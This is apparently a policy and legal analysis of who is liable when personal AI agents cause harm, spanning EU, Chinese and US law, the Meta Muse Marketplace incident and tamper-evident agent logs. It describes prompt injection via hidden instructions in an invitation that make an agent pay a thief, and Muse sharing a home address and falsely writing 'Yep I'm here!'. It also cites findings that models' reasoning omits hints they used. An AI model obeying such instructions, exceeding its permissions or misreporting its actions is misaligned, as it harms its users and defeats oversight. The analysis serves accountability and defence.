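Controllers must also put security measures in place beforehand that suit the risk. The AEPD presents a "rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard, under which an agent may have at most two of three risky features. These are the same as Willison's "lethal trifecta", except that the third is acting automatically rather than sending information out. The dinner agent could therefore comply with the rule by asking the user before it sends anything.

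### The AI Act after the postponement

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed several duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table shows the position in December 2026 and the CRA's timetable as adopted in 2024.

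| Duty | Who has to comply | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: no harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Agent providers, and businesses that use agents | Yes |
| AI Act: tell people when they are dealing with AI | Agent providers | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: documentation for general-purpose models, and risk management for the most powerful | Model developers | Yes |
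| AI Act: safety requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly providers of agents for high-risk uses | No, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| CRA: report exploited security flaws and severe incidents | Makers of agent software and operating systems | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| CRA: secure design, secure defaults and security updates | Makers of agent software and operating systems | No, from 11 December 2027 |

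Even without the postponement, the high-risk rules would not have applied to the dinner agent, because they cover uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. The rules could apply to a recruiter who turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, because under Article 25 someone who changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties.

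Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency rules kept their original date. They require a provider to design an AI system so that the people it interacts with know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The user already knows, but Ben may not if the agent messages him from the user's account and then replies to his questions. The rule makes most sense if it protects Ben too, but it is less clear whether a single message announcing a new date counts as an interaction.

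The ban on manipulation applies only when a practice seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A dishonest agent that steers bookings towards restaurants that pay commission would not meet that test if the only harm were a slightly overpriced dinner. Consumer law fits this case better because it prohibits misleading customers about commercial motives.

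Model developers have more duties. They must document their models and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help qualify it as a systemic risk, and that the assessment must consider how the model behaves as an agent. The Commission can therefore question a developer about prompt injection, but mainly about large-scale dangers, and no one is required to assess the risk to one person's inbox.

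The AI Act imposes no duties on an operating system as such. Google has duties as the provider of Gemini and the developer of its model, but not for deciding which agents may use Android. The Act's rules for those who deploy AI systems also don't apply to individuals who use an agent for private purposes.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, so it applies to both an agent installed on a phone and the phone's operating system. It also covers a maker's own remote servers if the product needs them to work. It largely does not cover an agent available only as a website. When a start-up builds on another company's model, the start-up has the duty to check components. It is less clear whether the model developer also has duties if it offers the model only over a remote connection.

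The law classes operating systems and browsers as "important products", whose makers face stricter checks. The makers can assess their own products only if they follow recognised standards in full. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. A browser with a built-in agent, such as Comet, would be in this group, but an ordinary agent app might not be, even if it can read more of the user's data.

Once the CRA's main duties apply, the maker of the dinner agent will have to release it without known exploitable flaws and supply free security updates, generally for at least five years. The CRA also has a data minimisation rule, which limits a product to the data its intended purpose requires. An agent that copied the whole address book to find four phone numbers could therefore violate the CRA as well as a privacy law.

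Only the reporting duties applied by December 2026. A maker that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. The attack on Gemini that SafeBreach demonstrated would not have triggered this duty even if the law had applied at the time, because nobody is known to have used it outside research. The authorities will therefore hear about attacks on agents sooner, but not necessarily about flaws that aren't yet known to have been exploited.

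The timetable also weakens the Commission's case for opening Android. Google has to make the 11 features work for rival agents by 1 August 2027, but the CRA's design rules start more than four months later. Until then, agents that use the restricted features will have to meet some security standards to be certified. Agents that only listen to the microphone or watch the screen need no certificate, so the GDPR's general security duty will have to be enough for them. The Commission could close this gap by letting Google require these agents to have the CRA's basic safeguards before the design rules start.

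### China's three tiers of decision

In May 2026, the Chinese government issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents, which sort decisions into three tiers: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make autonomously. For the dinner, an agent could reasonably check autonomously whether Friday is free, but paying a new deposit ought to need authorisation. Accepting a loan to cover the €450 menus would probably be a decision for the user alone.

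This goes further than the EU's laws in one respect, because a rule about who takes which decision directly covers an agent that spends too much at a legitimate restaurant. The GDPR barely covers that case, since it mostly regulates what happens to personal data. Someone must still decide which tier an unfamiliar action belongs in, and an agent that makes this judgement itself could put an expensive purchase in the wrong one.

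Accounts conflict over whether the Opinions bind companies. Documents of this type normally set policy rather than law. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties, so a company could not be fined for breaching the Opinions alone. They can still have considerable influence, because officials may use them to interpret laws that do carry penalties, and Chinese companies have good reason to follow policies that regulators announce.

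China's main binding law on personal data is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Like the GDPR, it exempts individuals' personal and family affairs and limits companies to the data they need. But it has no general "legitimate interest" ground, so a provider would find it harder to justify reading even Ben's harmless reply without his consent. A company that relies on consent to process sensitive information, such as health or financial account data, must get separate consent for it.

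Draft rules from January 2026 cover app permissions but, as a proposal, created no legal duties. Such rules are well suited to regulating assistants that leave accessibility access on after a task. They fit the Doubao phone less well, because its assistant's ability to inject taps is built into the system. A final version would be more useful for agents if it limited what preinstalled software may do as well as what apps may request.

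### The United States

Federal privacy enforcement against companies relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can apply it to agents without an agent-specific law. For example, a provider that promises screenshots stay on the phone and then uploads them has deceived its customers.

The FTC has already applied this law to a product that captured what was on a screen. In 2017, the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and New Jersey. Its televisions had used the pixels on the screen to identify what people were watching and sent the results to the company, which had not adequately informed viewers. Vizio's software was much simpler than an agent, but the case shows that capturing a screen without clear notice can break the law even when nobody has lost money. The case is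 less helpful against an agent that makes a bad decision after its terms have disclosed everything.

State laws can give the guests more protection. California's privacy law treats the contents of a person's emails and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and an agent provider reading Clara's message is not the intended recipient. The law protects California residents even if they are not the business's customers. But many start-ups are too small to be covered, and individuals can sue under the law only over certain data breaches.

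Washington State's My Health My Data Act fits Clara's case better. A company may collect a person's health data only with that person's consent, or where necessary for a service that person requested. Clara requested nothing, so the user's instruction to move dinner would not be enough. Individuals can also sue under this law. A provider that serves users across the country can't easily tell which of their friends live in Washington, so the simplest way to comply may be to keep everyone's health messages off its servers.

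### Enforcement so far

No authority in the EU, Britain, China or the United States appears to have used these laws to fine a company over an agent with broad device access or to order changes to one. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is a private lawsuit about access to a website, so it is not an example of such enforcement.

The closest thing to official action against a device agent is a warning from the Dutch data protection authority. On 12 February 2026, it warned against using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, citing major risks of data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. The authority had good reason to address users. When people run open-source software on their own computers, its developers may never receive the data, so they may not be data controllers, and the household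 exemption can cover the users. If the model also runs locally, a privacy regulator may have no company to fine.

Regulators have also looked at related products. The ICO questioned Microsoft about Recall in 2024. Hamburg's report on Meta's glasses includes a physical teardown and an analysis of the companion app's network traffic. An authority could examine an agent similarly by putting a private message on a test phone and checking whether it reached the provider's server.

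Most other official work on agents is advice. The ICO says its January 2026 report is neither guidance nor a formal regulatory expectation, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. In August, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published an introduction to agents with suggested safeguards. TrustArc (2026) lists the document as non-binding. In July, CIANum expected the EDPB and the European Commission to publish guidelines by the end of the year on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and urged the EDPB to write recommendations specifically for agents.

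The ICO's *Tech futures* report holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their services. Members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, so suppliers need to make it suitable before they sell it. This position is hard to reconcile with suppliers asking users to approve everything and then blaming them for what they approved.

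The shortage of cases does not mean that providers are complying. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is a strong incentive to comply if companies expect regulators to impose them. But the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads a cross-border case. For Google, Apple and Meta, that is the Irish authority, so enforcement depends heavily on one regulator's priorities. Clara could start a case by complaining to the authority where she lives, but first she would have to find out that her friend's agent had read her message.

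## Who is liable when an agent causes harm across several apps?

One evening in late September 2026, a stranger came to an apartment building in Toronto to buy a computer keyboard from Matt Robb, a technology reviewer. Meta's agent Muse had arranged the visit, but Robb didn't know anyone was coming and was out.

- Robb listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location. He also chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so replies could go out without his approval, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*.
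- Muse accepted a low offer, sent the address and agreed to a visit. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports that it also messaged "Yep I'm here!" while the buyer stood outside. It told Robb about the visit late that night, after sending the buyer an apology from his account.
- The buyer relied on messages from Robb's account, waited about 20 minutes, left and gave him a negative rating.
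- Meta built Muse and wrote the permission prompt. Its executive David Singleton said a review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that his standing permission covered a reply template that included the address. Muse may have stayed within its settings without Robb understanding what they allowed. In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting.

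Robb and the buyer made amends, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). But the buyer had wasted an evening, and a dishonest visitor could have robbed the apartment. Someone seeking compensation could try several legal routes, most of which predate agents like Muse.

### Does the agent's deal bind the user?

The buyer could argue that Robb had sold the keyboard and had to hand it over at the agreed price. To win, the buyer would need to show that the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and that the law attributes Muse's messages to Robb.

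In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) makes this fairly easy. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the 1999 model law. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the main rule, as shown in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual, and two electronic agents can form one even if no human knew about it. Ontario, where Robb lives, has a similar statute.

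UETA's drafters regarded the program as a tool. If a person's computer orders goods when stock runs low, the order is that person's act, just as if an employee had placed it. The drafters had programs with preset rules in mind, but foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law. The more cautious federal E-SIGN Act upholds a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, but does not specify when an action meets that test.

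UETA also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the result if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. The individual must also report the error promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it.

That rule protects someone who types 1,000 instead of 10 into a shop's automated order form, but not someone whose own agent does so, because the individual did not make the error. The user must then rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is stricter. American courts usually let one side escape a contract over its own mistake only if the mistake concerned something basic, made the deal materially worse for that side, and was not a risk that side had taken on. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason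 to know of it, unless enforcing the deal would be unconscionable.

When software makes a deal, it is hard to say what either side "knew", a problem Singapore's Court of Appeal faced in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority examined what the programmer had known and intended, found no attempt to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange in breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised something had gone wrong.

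Mance's approach would work better for agents. Nobody at Meta programmed Muse to accept that particular offer for that keyboard, so there is no programmer whose beliefs a court could examine. The United Nations' trade law commission proposed a similar rule in its 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. One party could not rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected that action. The rule has legal force only where a country adopts it.

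### Why Muse is not Robb's legal agent

If Robb had asked a friend to sell the keyboard, agency law would have applied. The friend would have owed him loyalty and reasonable care. If the friend had exceeded his authority, Robb could have rejected the deal, unless Robb had led the buyer to believe the friend had that authority. If Robb had rejected the deal, the buyer might have had a claim against the friend.

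None of this applies directly to Muse. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship between persons in which both agree that one will act for the other. It treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program has no money to pay damages and cannot agree to be loyal.

Agency law still offers useful ideas. Noam Kolt, a law professor, argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law has long dealt with helpers who know more than the people they act for and have discretion over how to act. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very quickly and in ways hard to understand.

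A court could instead treat the company behind the software as the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier of hiring software might count as the agent of the employers who used it, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. That ruling concerned discrimination law and came at an early stage of the case. If other courts extended its reasoning to personal agents, Meta could owe Robb duties of loyalty and obedience. The Ninth Circuit took a different view in its August 2026 decision on Perplexity, regarding the shopping assistant as the user's tool, but that case was about hacking.

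### Negligence and defective products

Robb could also sue Meta for negligence. He would have to prove that Meta owed him a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused him a kind of harm the law compensates. His best argument is that a reasonable company would not let one tap on "Allow Always" cover both the question "is it still available?" and a home address.

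Negligence depends on what people could have foreseen. Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI weakens this test because users often can't tell when a system is about to go wrong. A court might therefore find that Robb acted reasonably in trusting Muse and that Meta could not have predicted this exact failure. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should apply objective standards of behaviour to the people and companies who use AI, and that using a program instead of a person should not reduce the care they owe.

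California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. So Robb could not escape a claim in California simply by pointing out that Muse had acted by itself. But the law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else.

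A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision is a less reliable guide to personal agents, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to advise customers.

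Under product liability, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness, but American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, treating its app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned the app's design. To prove a design defect, a claimant in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. One obvious alternative would be a separate prompt before Muse sends an address. In federal court, Robb could not use a later improvement to Meta's prompt to prove the defect, because the rules of evidence exclude later repairs for that purpose.

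The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because American courts generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses through negligence or product liability, with some exceptions such as negligent misrepresentation. If an attacker had used the address to find Robb and injure him, Robb could claim for the injury, though Meta would blame the attacker. A user whose agent wastes money usually has only a contract claim.

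### Europe's new product liability law

Under EU Directive 2024/2853, software is a product. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An agent released earlier stays under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies it, which can happen through an update.

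The directive covers software whether it runs on a phone or a server, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, which other products it will work with, whether it can learn after release and which cybersecurity rules apply. An email agent that obeys instructions hidden in a message could well be defective, because its maker should expect strangers to email its users.

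Only certain kinds of damage count:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The old law excluded property damage below €500, and the new one has no such threshold. An agent that permanently erased ten years of family photos could therefore leave its provider owing substantial compensation. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy in itself, so it would not apply if an agent wasted €600 or gave a stranger someone's address. A European user could seek compensation for the disclosed address under Article 82 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove that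 they suffered some.

For damage that does count, the directive makes a claim much easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

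The claimant can also choose from several defendants. The agent provider is liable as the manufacturer, and the model developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can also be liable. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole amount from any one of them, and that company then has to pursue the others. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the companies owe, so a provider would owe just as much for erased photos even if a stranger's email had triggered the deletion.

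One defence available to companies is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. A provider would struggle to use it for prompt injection, because researchers have described the problem publicly for years.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people with purely financial losses. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence-type claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who loses only money because of an agent therefore still depends on national law and on general consumer and payment rules.

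### When is a payment unauthorised?

Payment law could provide the quickest remedy, because the customer complains to their bank, which is easy to find and has the money. In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the customer's card or login. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, in which case they bear all of it.

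American law also caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50 for credit cards, and gives debit card customers similar protection if they report the problem quickly. But a debit card payment or bank transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Congress probably wrote this exception with people such as dishonest relatives in mind. A bank could argue that it covers agents, and a customer could reply that software is not a person. For credit cards, the bank can also argue that the customer made the agent appear to have authority.

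Stripe, the payments company that handles Muse's purchases, has tried to settle liability by contract. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), a user who connects an agent to Stripe's Link wallet authorises the agent's transactions, "whether those transactions were intended by you or not". This includes purchases caused by bugs, hallucinations or departures from the user's instructions, but not those caused by Stripe's own technical failures. Under the terms, an agent's purchases do not count as unauthorised for the purposes of Link's protections for American consumers. The terms also describe the software as an "electronic agent" under UETA, which makes it harder for users to deny that its transactions bind them.

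Users can claim little else under these terms. Stripe generally caps its liability at $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater, and American users must go to arbitration individually instead of joining a class action. Stripe decides refunds case by case. According to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*, Muse purchases come with protections for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns. These would help someone whose agent bought the wrong shoes, but a restaurant booking can't be returned.

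Stripe has a reasonable argument for declining some of this risk. It doesn't control Muse, and it can't tell whether a user regrets a purchase or never wanted it. It has also reduced the risk at shops that don't accept Link by giving Muse a card number that works once and only for the approved purchase, so an attacker couldn't reuse it. But Stripe's contract doesn't prove that the agent provider has accepted the risk Stripe declined.

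Other companies also put the risk on users. Stripe's preview terms for developers make them responsible for an agent's transactions, even those they neither authorised nor reviewed. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made users fully responsible for their agents a few days after Meta bought it, as Digital Today reported in March.

Such terms can't override every law. Americans can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and EU consumers are not bound by unfair standard terms. A company also can't use its terms to exclude liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). But many users will read that they are responsible for everything and never complain, even where the term is void.

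### The dinner that cost €600

Suppose the user who wanted to move dinner to Friday lives in the EU. The agent books dinner for five at a new restaurant and pays a non-refundable €120 per person in advance. EU law usually gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel, but not for a restaurant booking on a specific date. The table shows how the outcome depends on why the agent made the booking.

| What went wrong | Who bears the loss at first | Whom the user can claim against | What is unsettled |
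|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction was vague | The user | The agent provider, but the claim is weak | Whether a competent agent must ask before spending this much |
| The model made an error | The user | The agent provider | How much accuracy users can expect, and how far the provider's terms can limit the claim |
| An email contained hidden instructions | The user, until the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised | The bank, the agent provider and the attacker | Whether permission given to an agent covers a payment that an attacker caused |
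| The app had a misleading button | The user | The restaurant, and possibly the booking app | Whether rules written for human shoppers protect someone whose agent pressed the button |

The user's instruction, "move dinner to Friday, somewhere nice", was vague. The restaurant did nothing wrong and can keep the money. The user could bring a claim against the agent's provider under a 2019 EU directive that requires digital services to meet consumers' reasonable expectations. Many people would expect an agent to ask before paying €600, especially if the provider advertised it as careful with money. But the directive's remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract, and a discount on a €10 subscription would not help much. Whether the user can also recover the €600 depends on national law, and the provider would argue that "somewhere nice" invited the expense.

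**The model error.** The user asked for Friday 11 December, and the agent booked the 18th. This claim is much stronger because the agent didn't follow a clear instruction. In Germany, for example, a company that breaches a contract has to prove that it wasn't at fault. The start-up would want to recover the money from the model developer, but business contracts for AI models often disclaim accuracy and cap liability, so it might have to absorb the loss.

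The user might also ask the restaurant to cancel. If the booking request had said "our anniversary on the 11th" next to the wrong date, the restaurant should have noticed the mistake. Without such a clue, it could reasonably hold the table and turn other customers away. German law sometimes lets a mistaken party cancel, but that party must compensate the other side for losses from relying on the deal. If the table stayed empty, the compensation could be most of the €600.

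A stranger's event invitation contained hidden instructions for the agent to prepay for a table at a restaurant that doesn't exist, and the attacker kept the money. The user's best claim is against the bank, because someone who allows an agent to pay for dinner has arguably not consented to pay a thief. The bank has a better defence if the user confirmed the €600 payment with a fingerprint, since a payment can be authorised even when the payer was deceived about what it was for. If the agent paid under a standing permission and nobody confirmed this payment, the result depends on how broadly a court reads that permission.

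The user could also argue that the provider should have protected the agent against a well-known attack. This is harder to argue when the attack passed through several apps, because each company can say that its own product worked and that the loss would not have happened without the others. The user may have no claim against the email company, which had no contractual duty to check invitations for instructions aimed at software.

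If the attacker had sent the money to a real restaurant, perhaps out of malice, an innocent business would have held a table. The law is unclear on how a court should treat such a booking. A court could compare it to a forged signature, which doesn't bind the person whose name is on it, or decide that the user chose to use a tool that strangers can manipulate and should bear the risk.

The booking app's button was labelled "Hold table", but pressing it charged €600. Under EU law, a button that places a paid order must be clearly labelled with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If it isn't, the consumer is not bound by the order. In a 2022 case about a hotel booked on Booking.com, the Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button itself count. The user should therefore have a good claim for a refund from the restaurant.

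The rule should still apply when an agent presses the button, even if the restaurant argues that the rule protects humans from being rushed and that an agent can read the small print in a fraction of a second. The agent may read only a screenshot, and a business loses nothing by labeling its button honestly. An American user would have less specific protection, since UETA's error rule covers mistakes by individuals. But the restaurant caused this mistake, and ordinary contract law lets the other side cancel in that situation. Laws against deceptive business practices may also apply.

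In every version, the user first loses the €600 and then has to argue to get it back. Few people will hire a lawyer over that amount, so the rule about who bears the loss at first may matter more in practice than who would win in court.

### Making the provider pay regardless of fault

One proposal is to make agent providers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their agents caused even if they had been careful. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued for strict liability for autonomous machines, mainly driverless cars, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). Under his approach, the manufacturer would bear the cost of an unexplained failure and could spread it across all its customers, so a person who had done nothing wrong would not have to pay. Gabriel Weil made a related case in 2024 for strict liability for some advanced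 AI systems, although he was concerned with catastrophes rather than errors in everyday tasks.

Ryan Abbott, another law professor, objects that strict liability can discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he proposed that once a manufacturer shows that its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's mistakes under negligence. This is a good argument about cars, because human drivers cause many fatal accidents. It is less persuasive for agents that book restaurants, because people who book their own tables rarely follow an email's instructions to pay a stranger.

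Strict liability also needs a limit, or the start-up would have to compensate anyone who regretted an expensive dinner. Courts would still have to decide whether the agent had caused a loss or done what the user asked. The proposal works reasonably well for the model error and the hidden instructions, but the vague instruction would still lead to a dispute about what the user meant.

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

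Guido Calabresi argued instead in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. Catherine Sharkey applied this idea to online shopping in *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022), arguing that a platform such as Amazon may be best placed to keep other sellers' dangerous goods from reaching its customers.

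This gives a sensible result in each version of the dinner example. The restaurant could fix its button in minutes, so it should pay for the misleading label. The start-up can install software that blocks payments prompted by strangers' emails, while an ordinary user couldn't build it. A user who wants to spend less than €100 can say so in a few words. But if people predictably forget to set a limit, the start-up could prevent more losses by having the agent ask before any large payment.

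Richard Posner questioned this approach in the 1970s, when Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed it into a legal test. He pointed out that preventing an accident often takes precautions by both sides, and that victims have less reason to be careful if they are always compensated. With agents, it would also be expensive to work out in every €600 dispute who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Lawmakers could instead decide in advance, with a different rule for each common kind of failure.

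### Sharing the loss

Shared liability would let the user recover damages from a group of companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Vladeck suggested a version of this for companies that build an autonomous machine together. An EU expert group proposed another in 2019 for products and services that several companies supply as a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim could show that some part of the unit had caused the damage, but not which part, all the companies would be liable.

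This would help the user when the start-up and its model developer blame each other. The two companies chose to work together and can agree beforehand how to split the costs. Making the email company pay for the restaurant's misleading button would be much harder to justify, because those two had no relationship until the agent copied data from one app to the other. A rule that covered every app the agent used would also give app companies another reason to block agents. Shared liability should therefore cover only companies that chose to build or sell the agent together.

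The best arrangement for consumers would probably borrow from payment law. The provider would refund all but the first €50 of a payment that broke a clear instruction or resulted from an attack, unless the user had been grossly negligent. It could then recover the money from the model developer, the restaurant or anyone else who caused the problem. A user who gave a vague instruction would get a refund only if the payment was larger than a reasonable person would make without asking first. Some users would lie about what they wanted, as some cardholders do now, and honest customers would pay for this through higher subscription prices.

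### Compulsory insurance

A right to a refund is worth little if the start-up has no money. In 1986, Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem and argued that a company has too little reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. Governments could require agent providers to carry liability insurance, as they do for drivers. Anat Lior argued in *Insuring AI* (2022) that insurers could also make AI safer by charging less to companies that take precautions. For example, an insurer might give a discount to a provider whose agent can't send money to someone mentioned only in an email from a stranger.

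Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt this last claim, arguing in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, also from 2022, that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to reduce their customers' risks. An insurer may find it cheaper to raise prices or exclude a danger than to investigate it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If insurers won't sell the cover, a requirement to buy it would keep start-ups out of the market and leave it to Google, Apple and Meta, which can pay claims themselves.

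Compulsory insurance would work better if it first covered small, frequent losses, such as mistaken purchases, and capped each claim. Insurers could learn much faster from thousands of €600 disputes than from one disaster. To set fair prices, they would need to know whether the user, the model, an attacker or the seller caused each loss.

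## How can anyone establish which party caused the error?

Suppose the user asks the bank to refund the €600 dinner. Who should pay depends on whether the instruction was vague, the model picked the wrong date, a stranger's invitation took over the agent or the restaurant mislabelled a button. The bank's records don't show which of these happened, and often nobody else has kept the evidence.

### Missing evidence

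When an agent uses its user's login, the restaurant's server records a visit by the user. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. An agent running under the user's laptop account creates the same problem.

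Each company also sees only part of the errand. The calendar service has the stranger's invitation, the booking app records that someone pressed "Hold table", and the bank has the amount. Connecting these records requires a log from the agent or the operating system. An app on a newer version of Android can't even log which agent called it.

The agent's own explanation is not reliable evidence. Muse told a buyer "Yep I'm here!" when its user was out. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic paper, examined cases in which a model had used a hint slipped into a test question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but hidden instructions can still tell an agent to give an innocent explanation.

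### What to record

Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. For the dinner, the records would need at least five kinds of entry.

| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's exact instruction | "Move dinner to Friday, somewhere nice" | Whether the instruction was too vague |
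| What the agent read, and where it came from | Hidden text in a stranger's event invitation | Whether an outsider manipulated the agent |
| The permission it relied on | A standing permission to pay deposits | Whether it had authority to spend €600 |
| Each action and its result | It pressed "Hold table" and the app charged €600 | Whether the app misled it |
| The agent and model versions | The versions running that evening | Whether an update caused the error |

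In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded much of this by placing a small program between an agent and its model, without altering the agent. Their format has no separate entry for permissions, probably because they designed it to help developers find bugs. A bank would need that entry to decide whether the user had authorised the payment.

The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and the dinner agent isn't one. Claimants can ask a court to order disclosure under Directive 2024/2853, but the company may have no logs to disclose.

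### Making changes visible

An agent provider facing a claim has a reason to edit its log. A digital signature on each entry shows which key signed it and whether anyone has changed it since, but doesn't reveal that an entry is missing. Linking the entries does. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the input changes, and includes the previous fingerprint in each calculation:

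hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the resulting fingerprint. If the start-up deletes entry 12, in which the agent read the stranger's invitation, the fingerprint for entry 13 no longer matches.

The start-up could still recalculate all the later fingerprints and sign the altered log. To rule this out, it has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system it doesn't control, such as the user's phone or an independent timestamping service. An altered log would then not match the fingerprint stored there.

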